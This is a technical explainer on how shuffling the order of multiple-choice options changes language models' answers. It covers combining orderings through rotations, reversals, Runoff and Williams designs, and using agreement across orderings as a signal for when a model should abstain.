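# Voting over shuffled answer orders, and using agreement between orders to decide when a language model should abstain

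## Why the order of the options changes a model's answer

Researchers test large language models with multiple-choice questions, and developers use the same format when a model has to pick from a fixed list, such as diagnoses or complaint categories. The model's choice should depend only on what the options say, but it often also depends on their order, so a model may pick a different option when the same options are shuffled. Permutation voting addresses this by asking the question under several orderings, matching each answer to the text of the option it points to, and taking a vote. The share of orderings that agree can also serve as a measure of confidence, and low agreement as a reason to withhold the answer. How well this works depends on why the order changes the answer.

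Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, give a small example. A school science question asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, and Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, answers it under two orderings:

| | A | B | C | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ordering | heat | light | solar | electrical | A (heat) |
| Second ordering | electrical | heat | light | solar | A (electrical) |

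The model answered A both times, but A was a different option each time. Two further rotations of the list put "solar" and then "light" at A, and the model answered A again. Its choice of letter never changed, but it gave four different answers when judged by *option content*, meaning the text of an option wherever it appears in the list. It was right only once, when "heat" came first. Ok and colleagues therefore count changes by content. Their *flip rate* is the share of questions whose chosen content changes across the orderings tried, so the radiator question counts as a flip.

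In the three orderings where the model chose wrongly, it still gave the right answer, "heat", probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32. It gave the remaining 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68 to whichever option was in position A.

### Reading an answer, and how sure it is

Those probabilities come from the way of reading an answer that takes the least computation. A language model works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. After a prompt that ends in "Answer:", researchers can compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and take the largest, without the model writing anything. If a commercial service hides the probabilities, they usually let the model write a letter and extract it from the text. A third method is to have the model write out its reasoning before the letter, which is called chain-of-thought prompting.

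The three ways of reading a model's answer can disagree. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested all three on MedGemma, Google's medical model, with 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The 4-billion-parameter version got 51.8% right when its answers were read from letter-token probabilities, 47.6% when they were read from the letter it wrote, and 41.9% when it reasoned first. The distribution of its letter-token answers over the four letters was also much closer to that of the correct answers. But token probabilities are not always the steadier reading. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), earlier work found that written answers were more robust to reordering when the two readings disagreed. A flip rate therefore depends on both the model and how its answers are read.

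Random decoding can also change a model's answer. If the software always takes the most probable token, an identical prompt should give an identical answer, and Ok and colleagues rely on this to attribute every flip to the reordering. If the software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, answers vary from run to run. *Resampling* means asking the identical prompt several times with random draws. It is no substitute for reordering. In the second ordering above, resampling would return "electrical" about 56 times in 100, so taking more samples would make "electrical" more likely to win the majority.

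A *confidence* score is a number that should be higher when an answer is more likely to be right. The probability of the chosen letter is an obvious candidate. *Calibration* is how well confidence matches actual accuracy, so about 68% of answers with a confidence of 0.68 should be correct. The radiator question shows how a single ordering can mislead. Phi-3-mini gave "light" a probability of 0.68, the highest among its three wrong answers, because it was listed as option A. A system can use confidence to decide when to *abstain*, by withholding an answer or passing the question to a person or another system. If the score depends on the letter as well as the content, the system will abstain on some of the wrong questions.

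### The answer-moving experiment

The best-known demonstration dates from 2023 and used models that have long been superseded. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, took MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and moved every correct answer to the same letter. Accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows for three of their models:

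| Model | Original places | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

When every correct answer was moved to A, llama-30B overtook gpt-3.5-turbo, which had beaten it by 14 points with the original order, even though the questions tested the same knowledge. This happened because llama-30B favoured A. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters, it chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Such a bias raises a model's score when A is always correct and lowers it when D is. Different models favoured different letters, and Zheng and colleagues found no consistent pattern even within a family of models that shared training data.

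### A letter or a place in the list

A model that chooses A too often could be favouring the token "A" or whichever option comes first. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a plausible reason for each kind of preference. The token "A" may be more common in English than "D", and the option listed last may benefit from being the most recent text. The usual layout cannot separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, because D is always last. *PageRecall* (2026) had this problem with a system that chose D too often. Moving the correct answer to a different position does not separate them either, because the letters stay in the same order.

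To separate the effect of an option's letter from that of its position, Zheng and colleagues changed the letters. In one test they shuffled them, so that a list might run B, D, A, C down the page. In another they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its choice. They grouped the questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured the imbalance as the standard deviation of accuracy across the groups. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU it was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with shuffled letters and 1.0 without letters. If position had been the main cause, shuffling the letters should have evened out the differences between them. Zheng and colleagues concluded that the letter tokens were a primary cause, and that position preference was real but irregular. It remained pronounced in llama-30B without letters. In two Llama 2 models, removing the letters slightly increased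 the imbalance on some benchmarks, perhaps because the two preferences had offset each other.

The removal test changes both what the model sees and what it has to produce. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) varied the two separately. They wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, so that only the format could raise accuracy above 25%. They labelled the options with letters or dashes, and asked for either a letter or the full option text as the answer. Asking for the full text brought accuracy closer to chance than replacing the letters did. This somewhat weakens the inference from the removal test that letter tokens cause the bias. It doesn't weaken it more because the prompts contained five worked examples whose correct answers were in the same position as those of the test questions, so the models could copy that pattern without having a built-in bias towards a letter. On real benchmarks,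 combining dashes with full-text answers cut the variance of accuracy across answer positions to about a third, averaged over 13 models. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the combination made no difference on average.

More recent evidence suggests that position matters more than the label. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the four options of questions from a Ukrainian exam for judges but hid the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, where an even spread would give 25%. It picked the last option between 31.0% and 47.7% of the time, depending on the labels. Ovcharov calls the bias "positional first and token-dependent second". But a Cyrillic А and a digit 1 are still the first labels of a familiar series, so an aversion to first labels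 would produce the same low rates. Zheng and colleagues' shuffled letters separate the effects of position and label more cleanly. A model is also likely to show a stronger bias when it has to guess without the question than when it can read it.

Some position preference may come from the architecture. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) uses this and other standard components to derive a built-in bias that often favours the beginning and end of a text over its middle. The analysis is about text in general, not lists of four options.

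Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers to read the internal states of two small models. Just after the last option, the classifiers could tell which place in the list held the winning option, even when the experimenters reassigned the letters. They could identify the letter only shortly before the model had to answer. These results suggest that a model first selects an option and then looks up its letter, so position and letter could influence the answer at different moments. A preference could then distort the selection, the lookup or both, but this is conjecture because the study did not measure order effects.

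The evidence does not settle how much of the effect comes from an option's letter and how much from its position, and the split probably differs between models. The distinction matters less for voting, because moving an option down an ordinary list changes both its letter and its position. Here, *letter preference* means a tendency to favour a letter or list position regardless of which option is there. In the simplest model of this tendency, that letter's score gets a fixed bonus.

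### Why some questions flip and others do not

A preference for A can't fully explain the effect of order, because most models don't answer A to every question, and on many questions the order makes no difference. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), who also studied models that are now obsolete, conjectured that order changes the answer only when two conditions hold. The model must be uncertain between its top two or three options, and a positional preference, which may differ from question to question, must then decide between them.

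To measure how much the order of options could change a model's score, researchers used the correct answers to find the most and least favourable ordering of each question. GPT-4 scored 92.3% on a set of logic puzzles with the options in their usual order, and reordering them could raise that score by 5.0 points or lower it by 8.1. InstructGPT, a weaker predecessor, scored 33.0% on abstract algebra in the usual order, but its score ranged from 2% to 72% depending on the ordering.

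Their case for uncertainty is indirect, since neither model gave them a confidence measure:

- The gap between best and worst orderings grew with a model's error rate across benchmarks.
- More than 60% of the questions that were order-sensitive for GPT-4 were also sensitive for InstructGPT. Many had near-synonyms as leading options, such as "overpriced" and "expensive" for what most items in shops are even when on sale.
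- When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of the sensitive questions.

The overlap between models seems the strongest evidence of these, because it shows that part of the problem lies in the questions. The correlation with error is partly built in, because a question that a model gets right under every ordering adds nothing to the gap. The 94% is hard to interpret alone, since a model that tends to answer yes might do so for insensitive questions too. To test the positional half of the conjecture, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had the models rank the options, then kept only the top two, in their original order. The shorter list should have been easier, but GPT-4's accuracy on a set of five-option commonsense questions went from 84.3% to 84.2%, even though the correct answer was among its top two 95.1% of the time. They took this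 as a sign that position still decided the answer when the top two options were close, though a model that simply ranks the wrong option first would produce the same result.

The conjecture has held up reasonably well. Ok and colleagues, who had access to the probabilities, found that flips were concentrated where the two leading options were close in probability. The conjecture also fits the radiator question, on which "heat" and whichever option was in place A shared nearly all the probability.

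### The effect in newer models

Reordering still changes many answers in some models. Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the options of medical questions in four ways and compared MedGemma's written answer each time with its answer to the original. On average, 59.1% of the answers changed. A random shuffle changed 57.8%, and moving every option along by one place changed 72.9%. Even swapping wrong options while leaving the correct one in place changed 36.1%. In one case, the model correctly answered B, "anterior ethmoidal artery", to a question about the blood supply of the nose. After a shuffle moved that artery to A, the model again answered B, which was now wrong.

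The 59.1% is good evidence that the problem still existed in 2026, but it is not a reliable measure of how large the problem is. In this experiment, accuracy fell from 47.6% to between 20% and 27% whenever the correct option moved, which is close to or below blind guessing. That drop is hard to reconcile with a separate experiment on 1,000 questions from the same exams, in which the same model averaged 45.1% over four orderings, with little variation between them.

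Larger general-purpose models are much steadier. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the answer-moving experiment on MMLU with eight newer models. For the small Qwen3-1.7B, the difference between the best and worst letter reached 56.9 points with five worked examples in the prompt and was 15.3 without them. For GPT-5.2 it ranged from 2.2 to 8.1 points depending on the prompt, and for DeepSeek-V4 from 1.5 to 8.1. Some of these models were steadier in English than in Chinese. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a difference of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The answer's position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

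Many answers can flip even when the difference in accuracy is small. If the model always chooses the same content for a question, its answer is always right or always wrong, whatever letter the correct option has, so only questions whose answers flip contribute to the difference. Gains and losses on those questions can cancel. When each option appears in each position once, the flip rate is therefore at least as large as the accuracy difference and may be much larger.

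On easy questions, though, the order of the options may have almost no effect. *Maya a1* (2026) tested the 31-billion-parameter model gemma4-31b on three simple classification tasks, under every rotation of the options. Accuracy was 97% or better, and the answer changed on 3 of 246 items. The conjecture about uncertainty predicts this, since a model that is nearly always right is seldom uncertain. *Bits or permutations?* cites a similar result from four commercial models, in which position bias was statistically detectable only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A ceiling effect could explain the upper limit, but the lower limit is hard to reconcile with MedGemma, which was right less than half the time and changed its answers more often than the results from those four models would suggest.

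## How combining orderings cancels letter and position preferences

Suppose a model gives a fixed bonus to whichever option is labelled A. If the options are rotated by one place and the question is asked again, the bonus goes to a different option. After a full round of rotations, every option has had the bonus once, so it should no longer favour any of them. Whether it cancels completely depends on how it combines with the model's scores for the options themselves, and on how the answers from the different rotations are combined.

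Zheng and colleagues describe the combination as a product. For one question under one ordering:

probability of a letter = preference for the letter × support for the content listed there ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Support* is the probability an answer's content would get if letters and positions had no influence. *Preference* is the model's combined preference for a letter and its position. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum, so the preference adds a fixed amount to the letter's score.

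The formula assumes that the support for an option's content does not depend on how the options are arranged, and that the preference for a letter is the same under every ordering of a question. The letter preference may differ between questions.

### Why rotation removes the preference

Rotating a list of K options one place at a time produces K *cyclic orderings*, across which each option's content appears once at every letter. Ten options have ten cyclic orderings but more than 3.6 million orderings in all, which is why Zheng and colleagues used only the rotations.

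Write c(W) for the support for a content W and b(A) for the preference for the letter A. With four options, W meets each letter once. Multiplying its probabilities from the four orderings gives

c(W)⁴ × b(A) × b(B) × b(C) × b(D) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × Z₃ × Z₄)

The other three contents are also paired with each letter once, so their products contain the same four preferences and the same four Zs. Only the c⁴ differs between contents. Taking the fourth root of each product (its *geometric mean*) and rescaling the four results to add up to 1 recovers the support exactly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, prove this by averaging logarithms, which is an equivalent calculation. Their software reads decisions from the letter probabilities of ordinary language models.

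The proof requires only that the set of orderings be balanced, meaning that each answer option appears equally often at each letter. Other balanced sets work just as well under this formula, but a few orderings drawn at random are usually unbalanced.

### A worked example

In an invented question with four options, W is correct. The model's support is 0.40 for W, 0.30 for X, 0.20 for Y and 0.10 for Z. Its letter preference is 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.2 for C and 0.1 for D. The first ordering below puts X at A, W at B, Y at C and Z at D. Multiplying support by letter preference gives 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 for X, 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.08 for W, 0.04 for Y and 0.01 for Z. Dividing each by the total of 0.28 gives the first row of probabilities.

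| Options at A, B, C, D | W | X | Y | Z | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, W, Y, Z | 0.286 | 0.536 | 0.143 | 0.036 | X |
| Z, X, W, Y | 0.381 | 0.286 | 0.095 | 0.238 | W |
| Y, Z, X, W | 0.182 | 0.273 | 0.455 | 0.091 | Y |
| W, Y, Z, X | 0.690 | 0.103 | 0.138 | 0.069 | W |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.385 | 0.299 | 0.208 | 0.108 | W |
| Geometric mean, rescaled | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | W |

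Asking once, with the options in a random one of these orderings, would give a wrong answer half the time. W gets two of the four votes, which is enough to win. W also wins under both means, but only the geometric mean recovers the support exactly.

The arithmetic mean comes close but is slightly too even, giving W too little and Z too much. The preferences don't cancel exactly because W's mean is c(W) × ¼ × [b(B)/Z₁ + b(C)/Z₂ + b(D)/Z₃ + b(A)/Z₄], and the bracket has a different value for each answer. Another answer has each letter in a different ordering, so the letter preferences in its bracket have different divisors.

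### When the approximations go wrong

With other numbers, the arithmetic mean picks the wrong option. Suppose the support is 0.36 for W, 0.34 for X, 0.25 for Y and 0.05 for Z, and the preference is 0.4 for each of A and B and 0.1 for each of C and D. Over the same four orderings, X averages 0.341 and W only 0.332. This happens because rotation keeps the same options next to each other (counting the last option as next to the first). W shares the favoured letters, A and B, once with X and once with Y, which both have substantial support. X shares them once with W and once with Z, which has very little. The geometric mean still gives 0.36 for W, and W still wins the vote count, with two votes to one each for X and Y.

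Counting votes has a different weakness, because it ignores how close each answer was. On the radiator question, Phi-3-mini answered A under all four rotations, so the four options tied with one vote each. Over the three orderings that the model got wrong, "heat" had a total probability of 1.20, and no other option had more than 0.68. "Heat" also had the highest probability in the fourth ordering, so averaging the probabilities gives the right answer.

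With the geometric mean, an option that gets almost no probability under one ordering has little chance of being chosen, even if it does well under the others.

Which mean cancels a preference exactly depends on the formula. *BayesBench* (2026), a test of how models update probabilities as evidence arrives, assumes that each position shifts an option's probability by a fixed amount. Under that assumption, the shifts sum to zero over the rotations, so the arithmetic mean cancels them exactly. But the assumption can't hold when a model is nearly certain, since subtracting 0.05 from a probability of 0.01 would give a negative number. In the product formula, a preference has little effect once one option's content has nearly all the support, which fits better with the evidence that answers flip mostly when the leading options are close.

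In practice the choice of mean may not matter much. Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested both on a small model that they had trained to choose among listed options. They measured how far accuracy falls from its average over the tested orderings to the share of questions that the model gets right under all of them:

| Fall in accuracy, points | MMLU (4 options) | MMLU-Pro (10 options) |
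|---|---|---|
| One ordering | 9.1 | 17.1 |
| Rotations, arithmetic mean | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Rotations, geometric mean | 2.6 | 8.8 |

The geometric version also divided out an estimate of the model's general position preference, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula. Still, it gives no evidence that the exact formula improves results. Both versions also leave considerable order dependence on MMLU-Pro, which the product formula does not predict for the geometric mean.

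Liu and colleagues also tried estimating the position preference once and dividing it out of every answer, without rotating. On MMLU-Pro this left the fall at 17.8 points, no better than with no correction. They take this to mean that most of the order dependence in their model was specific to each question. Rotation can cancel question-specific preferences because it compares orderings of the same question.

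### What an ordering and its reversal cancel

A cheaper scheme asks only twice, once with the options in a given order and once with the list reversed, and multiplies each content's two probabilities. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C. A content therefore gets the preferences for A and D if it started at either end, and those for B and C if it started in the middle. Ok and colleagues worked out which preferences this removes. On the logarithmic scale, where preferences are bonuses that add up:

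| Shape of preference | A | B | C | D | Total for an outer option (A + D) | Total for an inner option (B + C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift from A to D | +3 | +1 | −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Outer over inner | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| A alone | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +2 | −2 |

Combining an order with its reverse cancels a preference that changes steadily down the list, because each answer loses in one order what it gains in the other. A preference for the outer letters survives because the outer options stay on the outside when the list is reversed. A preference for A alone becomes a weaker preference for both outer options.

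In the worked example, the model mainly favors the letter A. The first ordering alone gave the wrong answer, X, with a probability of 0.536. Adding the reversed ordering Z, Y, W, X and taking the rescaled geometric mean gives W 0.382, X 0.320, Y 0.191 and Z 0.107. Two orderings are therefore enough to select the correct answer, W, in this example, though X's probability is still slightly above its support because X is at an outer letter (A or D) in both orderings.

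To check the arithmetic on real scores, Ok and colleagues added artificial preferences of known shape to their models' scores on MMLU questions. A drift or an alternating preference changed none of the answers that came from multiplying an ordering with its reversal, but an outer-over-inner preference remained almost in full. The models' own preferences were mixtures, and few ran steadily from one end of the list to the other. On four-option benchmarks, reversal could not cancel about half of a typical preference, measured by its standard deviation across the letters.

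Across all benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy was on average 16.7 points higher when the correct answer had the best letter than when it had the worst. Multiplying each option's probability by its probability in the reversed order cut this gap to 8.2 points. Using all four rotations of a four-option question would cancel all the preference shapes in the table, but it would take twice as much compute as using the original order and its reversal.

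### Where the product formula breaks down

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds up each option's log-probabilities over four rotations and calls the result "a position-free choice". If the product formula were right, the choice would be position-free, and reversing or shuffling the list before rotating it would not change the combined answer.

Zhang and colleagues ran this test on eleven models with two 20-option tasks, sorting bank customers' messages by intent and newsgroup posts by topic. With a single ordering, reversing the list changed 32.8% of the answers on the bank messages and 33.4% on the posts. After averaging logarithms over all 20 rotations, reversal still changed 13.8% and 18.3%. On a yes-or-no task, averaging eliminated the changes, but this is weak evidence about the formula because two options have only two orderings and the rotations include both.

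So something other than a fixed letter preference depends on the arrangement. One possible cause is that the options affect each other, since what a model computes for the fifth option can depend on the four before it. Rotation moves each option through every letter but keeps the options in the same sequence, except where the list wraps round. Liu and colleagues found some support for this explanation on MMLU-Pro. With ten rotations, worst-case accuracy was 8.7 points below average accuracy, while with only eight random orderings the gap was 7.8 points. They think the fixed relative order is probably the reason.

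A more direct test comes from Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*. They used the same two kinds of task, with 20 options and 600 questions in all. First they asked the model about each option alone, as a yes-or-no question, so that no list and no letters were involved. The three options with the highest scores became the candidates. The other 17 usually had almost no probability between them. Then they shuffled the lists in three ways and counted how many answers changed from the original ordering:

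| What moved | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the three candidates, among their own places | 14.0% | 7.2% |
| Only the other 17 options | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| All 20 options | 17.8% | 11.0% |

Moving the 17 options that the model had in effect ruled out, while every candidate kept its letter and place, changed about as many answers as moving the candidates. Under the product formula, the choice between two candidates depends only on their own support and letters, so rearranging the other options should not affect it.

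A letter preference could produce some of these changes if a ruled-out option landed on a favoured letter and the model chose it. This is plausible for Qwen3-8B on the bank messages, where 47% of the answers that changed under a full shuffle moved between a candidate and a non-candidate, and another 10% moved between two non-candidates. On the newsgroup posts, the shares were only 18% and 2%. A letter preference therefore probably can't explain the whole 15.3%, and it can't explain why so many answers still depended on the order after Zhang and colleagues had averaged over the rotations.

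Shuffling changes far fewer rotation-averaged answers when the lists are short. When Huang and colleagues cut the lists from 20 options to four, the share of these answers that changed fell from 8.0% to 2.5%, averaged over both models and both tasks. Other factors matter too. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and harder questions, shuffling changed 24.7% of Qwen3-8B's rotation-averaged answers.

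Uncertainty seems to explain why shuffling changes more answers on longer lists, since the model was unsure more often when there were more options. Huang and colleagues grouped the 20-option questions by the probability of the leading option when the model scored each option alone. Shuffling changed more than a third of Qwen3-8B's single-ordering answers where this probability was below 0.8, and 7% where it was at least 0.999. The ordinary letter probabilities did not reveal much of this uncertainty, as the top answer averaged at least 93% in every group.

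### Runoff

Huang and colleagues' remedy, called Runoff, removes the unlikely options before it compares the rest. It works in two steps:

1. The model judges each option alone, as in the experiment above. Runoff turns the yes-or-no scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and keeps the smallest group of leading options that holds at least 99% of the total and has at least three members.
2. Runoff ranks these candidates by score and lists them in that order and in every rotation of it. It averages the logarithms of the letter probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues do, and picks the winner.

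For example, if the candidates are ranked P, Q, R, the model sees them in the order P, Q, R; then Q, R, P; then R, P, Q. The ranking comes from scores that don't involve a list, so the model sees these same three lists whatever order the original question used. As long as the model gives the same output for the same request, the final answer can't depend on the original order.

The method needs both steps, which together reached an average accuracy of 69.0% on the two open models. Picking the winner from the isolated scores gave 63.3%, since the model never compared the options. Listing the candidates once in ranked order raised this to 67.3%, but any preference for the first position then always helped the same candidate.

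Huang and colleagues also tested three commercial decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks. A change means the answer to the shuffled question differed from the answer to the original.

| Model | Changed, one ordering | Changed, rotations | Changed, Runoff | Accuracy, rotations | Accuracy, Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
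| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 66.8% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.4% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Mercury Decide | 9.8% | 5.4% | 1.4% | 78.4% | 78.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.2% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 77.2% | 77.0% |

The few changes left on Jev and Mercury Decide come from the services themselves, which can return different probabilities for identical requests.

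Runoff gets its zeros by fixing the arrangement, which can still influence the answer. With three candidates, it always uses the same three of the six possible orderings, and the other three might have given a different answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that sorting the options by their text before rotating them would also make the answer independent of the original order, though they did not test this. Unlike that method, Runoff removes ruled-out options from the list so that they can't disturb the comparison, but its accuracy in the table is no higher than that of plain rotation.

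The shortlist can also omit the correct answer, and rotation cannot recover an option that the first step dropped. With Qwen3-8B, the shortlist contained the correct option on about 90% of questions. Omissions were more common on questions that need reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, Runoff scored 51.6% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 53.1% for plain rotation, and 57.0% with Gemma 4 12B, compared with 60.1%.

Whether Runoff saves time depends on the number of options. With plain rotation, a model answering a 20-option question reads 20 lists of 20. With Runoff, it reads 20 single options and then, if there are four candidates, four lists of four. On the bank messages, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question with Runoff and 308 with plain rotation, but Runoff was slightly slower on questions with three to six options. Liu and colleagues built their own version and also found that no order dependence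 remained, but it used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as a single pass. With ten options, their version was already slower than plain rotation, taking 138 milliseconds compared with 90.

### Hiding the options from each other

If the trouble comes from options influencing each other, another approach is to stop the model from reading one option while it processes another. This takes a single pass and removes any effect of order. Two attempts at this had very different results. In one, Zhang and colleagues blocked the connections between options in Qwen2.5-7B, without retraining it, on an 18-option question. Accuracy was 4.2%, below the 5.6% expected from guessing, while averaging over rotations gave 63.3%. They concluded that the model needs to see the other options to choose among them.

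Liu and colleagues did much the same to their own model and lost 1.1 points of accuracy on average. When they trained the model with the connections blocked from the start, accuracy did not fall. Their model had a component trained to score each option, and this component could still draw on all the options at the end, which may be why the model lost so much less accuracy than an untouched general-purpose model. The method requires access to the model's internals. Users of a commercial service control only the prompt, so they have to combine orderings from outside the model.

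## Choosing the orderings, the voting rule and the budget

Combining orderings from outside the model takes several requests and a little bookkeeping. The *permutation vote* is the answer that comes from combining a model's answers or probabilities over several orderings. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Find the options that cannot move, such as "none of the above".
2. Choose the orderings.
3. Ask the question once per ordering, each time as a separate request. Keep the wording the same and, if possible, have the software always take the most probable token, so that only the order varies.
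4. Replace each letter in the answers, and in the probabilities if there are any, with the text of the option listed there.
5. Combine the results by counting votes or by averaging probabilities.
6. Break any tie with a rule that ignores letters and positions.
7. Record the answer under every ordering, and compute the *agreement*, which is the share of orderings whose answer equals the permutation vote.

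If step 4 is skipped, the vote counts letters instead of content. In the previous section's invented question, the model answered A, C, A and A over the four orderings. A would win with three votes, but those three As stood for X, Y and W, and the C also stood for W. The correct count gives W two votes and X and Y one each, so W wins with an agreement of 0.5.

If the software can't find a letter in an answer, for example because the model ran out of tokens while reasoning, that answer should stay in the record as a missing vote. Three matching answers and an unreadable one are weaker evidence than four matching answers, but both cases count as full agreement if the unreadable answer is dropped.

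### Options that cannot move

Some options depend on the order of the list. After a shuffle, "both A and B" refers to different contents, and "none of the above" means something else if it is listed second. Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) used two rules for such options in *LegalBench.PT*, a benchmark of 4,723 questions on Portuguese law. If an option cited another by its letter, they left the whole question in its original order. They kept any version of "none of the above" or "all of the above" last and shuffled the rest. A search for text patterns was enough to find these options, which appeared in only 18 questions.

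Other benchmarks have more options of this type. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, found them in 78 of the 1,140 MMLU questions they sampled, or about 7%. That option was the correct answer in 41 of the 78 questions, and it was in position D in 37 of those 41.

Canaverde and colleagues shuffled each question only once, to spread the correct answers over the letters. If their rules are used for a vote, a question that stays in its original order has only one answer and therefore no agreement score. The record should show that score as missing, because a reader could take a value of 1 to mean that several orderings had agreed.

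Keeping one option last in every ordering also biases the vote. Rotating the other three options cancels the preferences among A, B and C, but the last option gets the preference for D every time. With the letter preferences of the invented question (0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1), each movable option's support is multiplied on average by 0.27, the geometric mean of the first three, and the last option's by 0.1. The vote would understate "none of the above" by a factor of 2.7 relative to the others, and more orderings of the same kind would not help. Rewriting the option once, before any shuffling, may avoid the problem, since wordings such as "both heat and light" and "none of the other options" make sense in any position.

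Shuffling an ordinal scale, such as ratings from "very negative" to "very positive", would destroy its natural sequence, so the obvious alternative is to reverse it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten frontier models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale, once with 1 as "very negative" and once with 1 as "very positive". The share of ratings that changed ranged from 8.5% (GPT-5.4) to 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). In six of the ten models, reversing the scale under random decoding changed significantly more ratings than repeating the same prompt did.

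Ordinal scales have an order problem too, but the evidence for voting on them is weak. Averaging over the original and reversed scales lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 1.1 points across five datasets. Wang and colleagues could not measure how much order dependence remained, because the averaged answer already used both directions. Reversing a five-point scale also leaves the middle option in place, so averaging would not remove a preference for the third position.

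### Which orderings to use

For options that can move, the choice of orderings depends mostly on balance and compute. Balance over letters means that every option appears equally often at each letter, which cancels a fixed letter preference. Balance over sequence means that every option comes before every other option as often as after it.

| Set of orderings | Calls for 4 options | Calls for 10 options | Balanced over letters | Balanced over sequence |
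|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffles | any number | any number | rarely | rarely |
| An ordering and its reversal | 2 | 2 | no | yes |
| Cyclic orderings | 4 | 10 | yes | no |
| Williams orderings | 4 | 10 | yes | yes |
| All orderings | 24 | 3,628,800 | yes | yes |

Using all orderings removes any dependence on the starting order, but the number of calls soon becomes impractical. Zheng and colleagues tried it on four-option questions but not on five-option ones, which would have needed 120 calls each. Random shuffles are the most flexible, since one can stop after any number of them. A single reversal needs the fewest calls, but it doesn't remove the preferences for outer over inner letters that Ok and colleagues identified.

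Cyclic orderings have been the usual compromise, but they keep the options in the same circular sequence. If the list is W, X, Y, the rotations are X, Y, W and Y, W, X. In all three, W is followed by X, X by Y, and Y by W, wrapping from the end of the list to the start where necessary. Only a reversal changes that direction. A model might favour W when it comes before X, X when it comes before Y, and Y when it comes before W. Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, call this kind of effect a precedence cycle and prove that averaging over rotations leaves it at full strength.

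Their remedy is a set of orderings that dates from a 1949 design for experiments by Williams. For four options it looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ordering | W | X | Z | Y |
| Second ordering | X | Y | W | Z |
| Third ordering | Y | Z | X | W |
| Fourth ordering | Z | W | Y | X |

Across the four orderings, each option appears once at each letter. The third ordering reverses the first and the fourth reverses the second, so each option comes before each other option in exactly two orderings. Each pair of options is also adjacent in exactly two. For any even number K of options, numbered from 0 to K − 1, the first ordering is the zigzag 0, 1, K − 1, 2, K − 2 and so on. Each further ordering adds 1 to every number in the previous one, with K − 1 wrapping around to 0. An odd number of options needs twice as many orderings for the same balance, so a five-option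 question takes ten calls.

Yuan and Yuan compared these sets at equal cost on MMLU-Pro questions cut to six options. They measured how much a model's probabilities varied with the order, and then what share of that variance remained after averaging six orderings. The results for their two newest models, with accuracy in per cent:

| Six calls spent on | Qwen3.8-27B, variance left | Gemma-4-31B, variance left | Qwen3.8-27B, accuracy | Gemma-4-31B, accuracy |
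|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffles | 16.6% | 16.5% | 68.3 | 74.1 |
| Three random orderings and their reversals | 12.0% | 13.6% | 69.1 | 75.0 |
| Cyclic orderings | 13.5% | 11.1% | 68.9 | 75.6 |
| Williams orderings | 5.2% | 6.6% | 69.6 | 76.5 |

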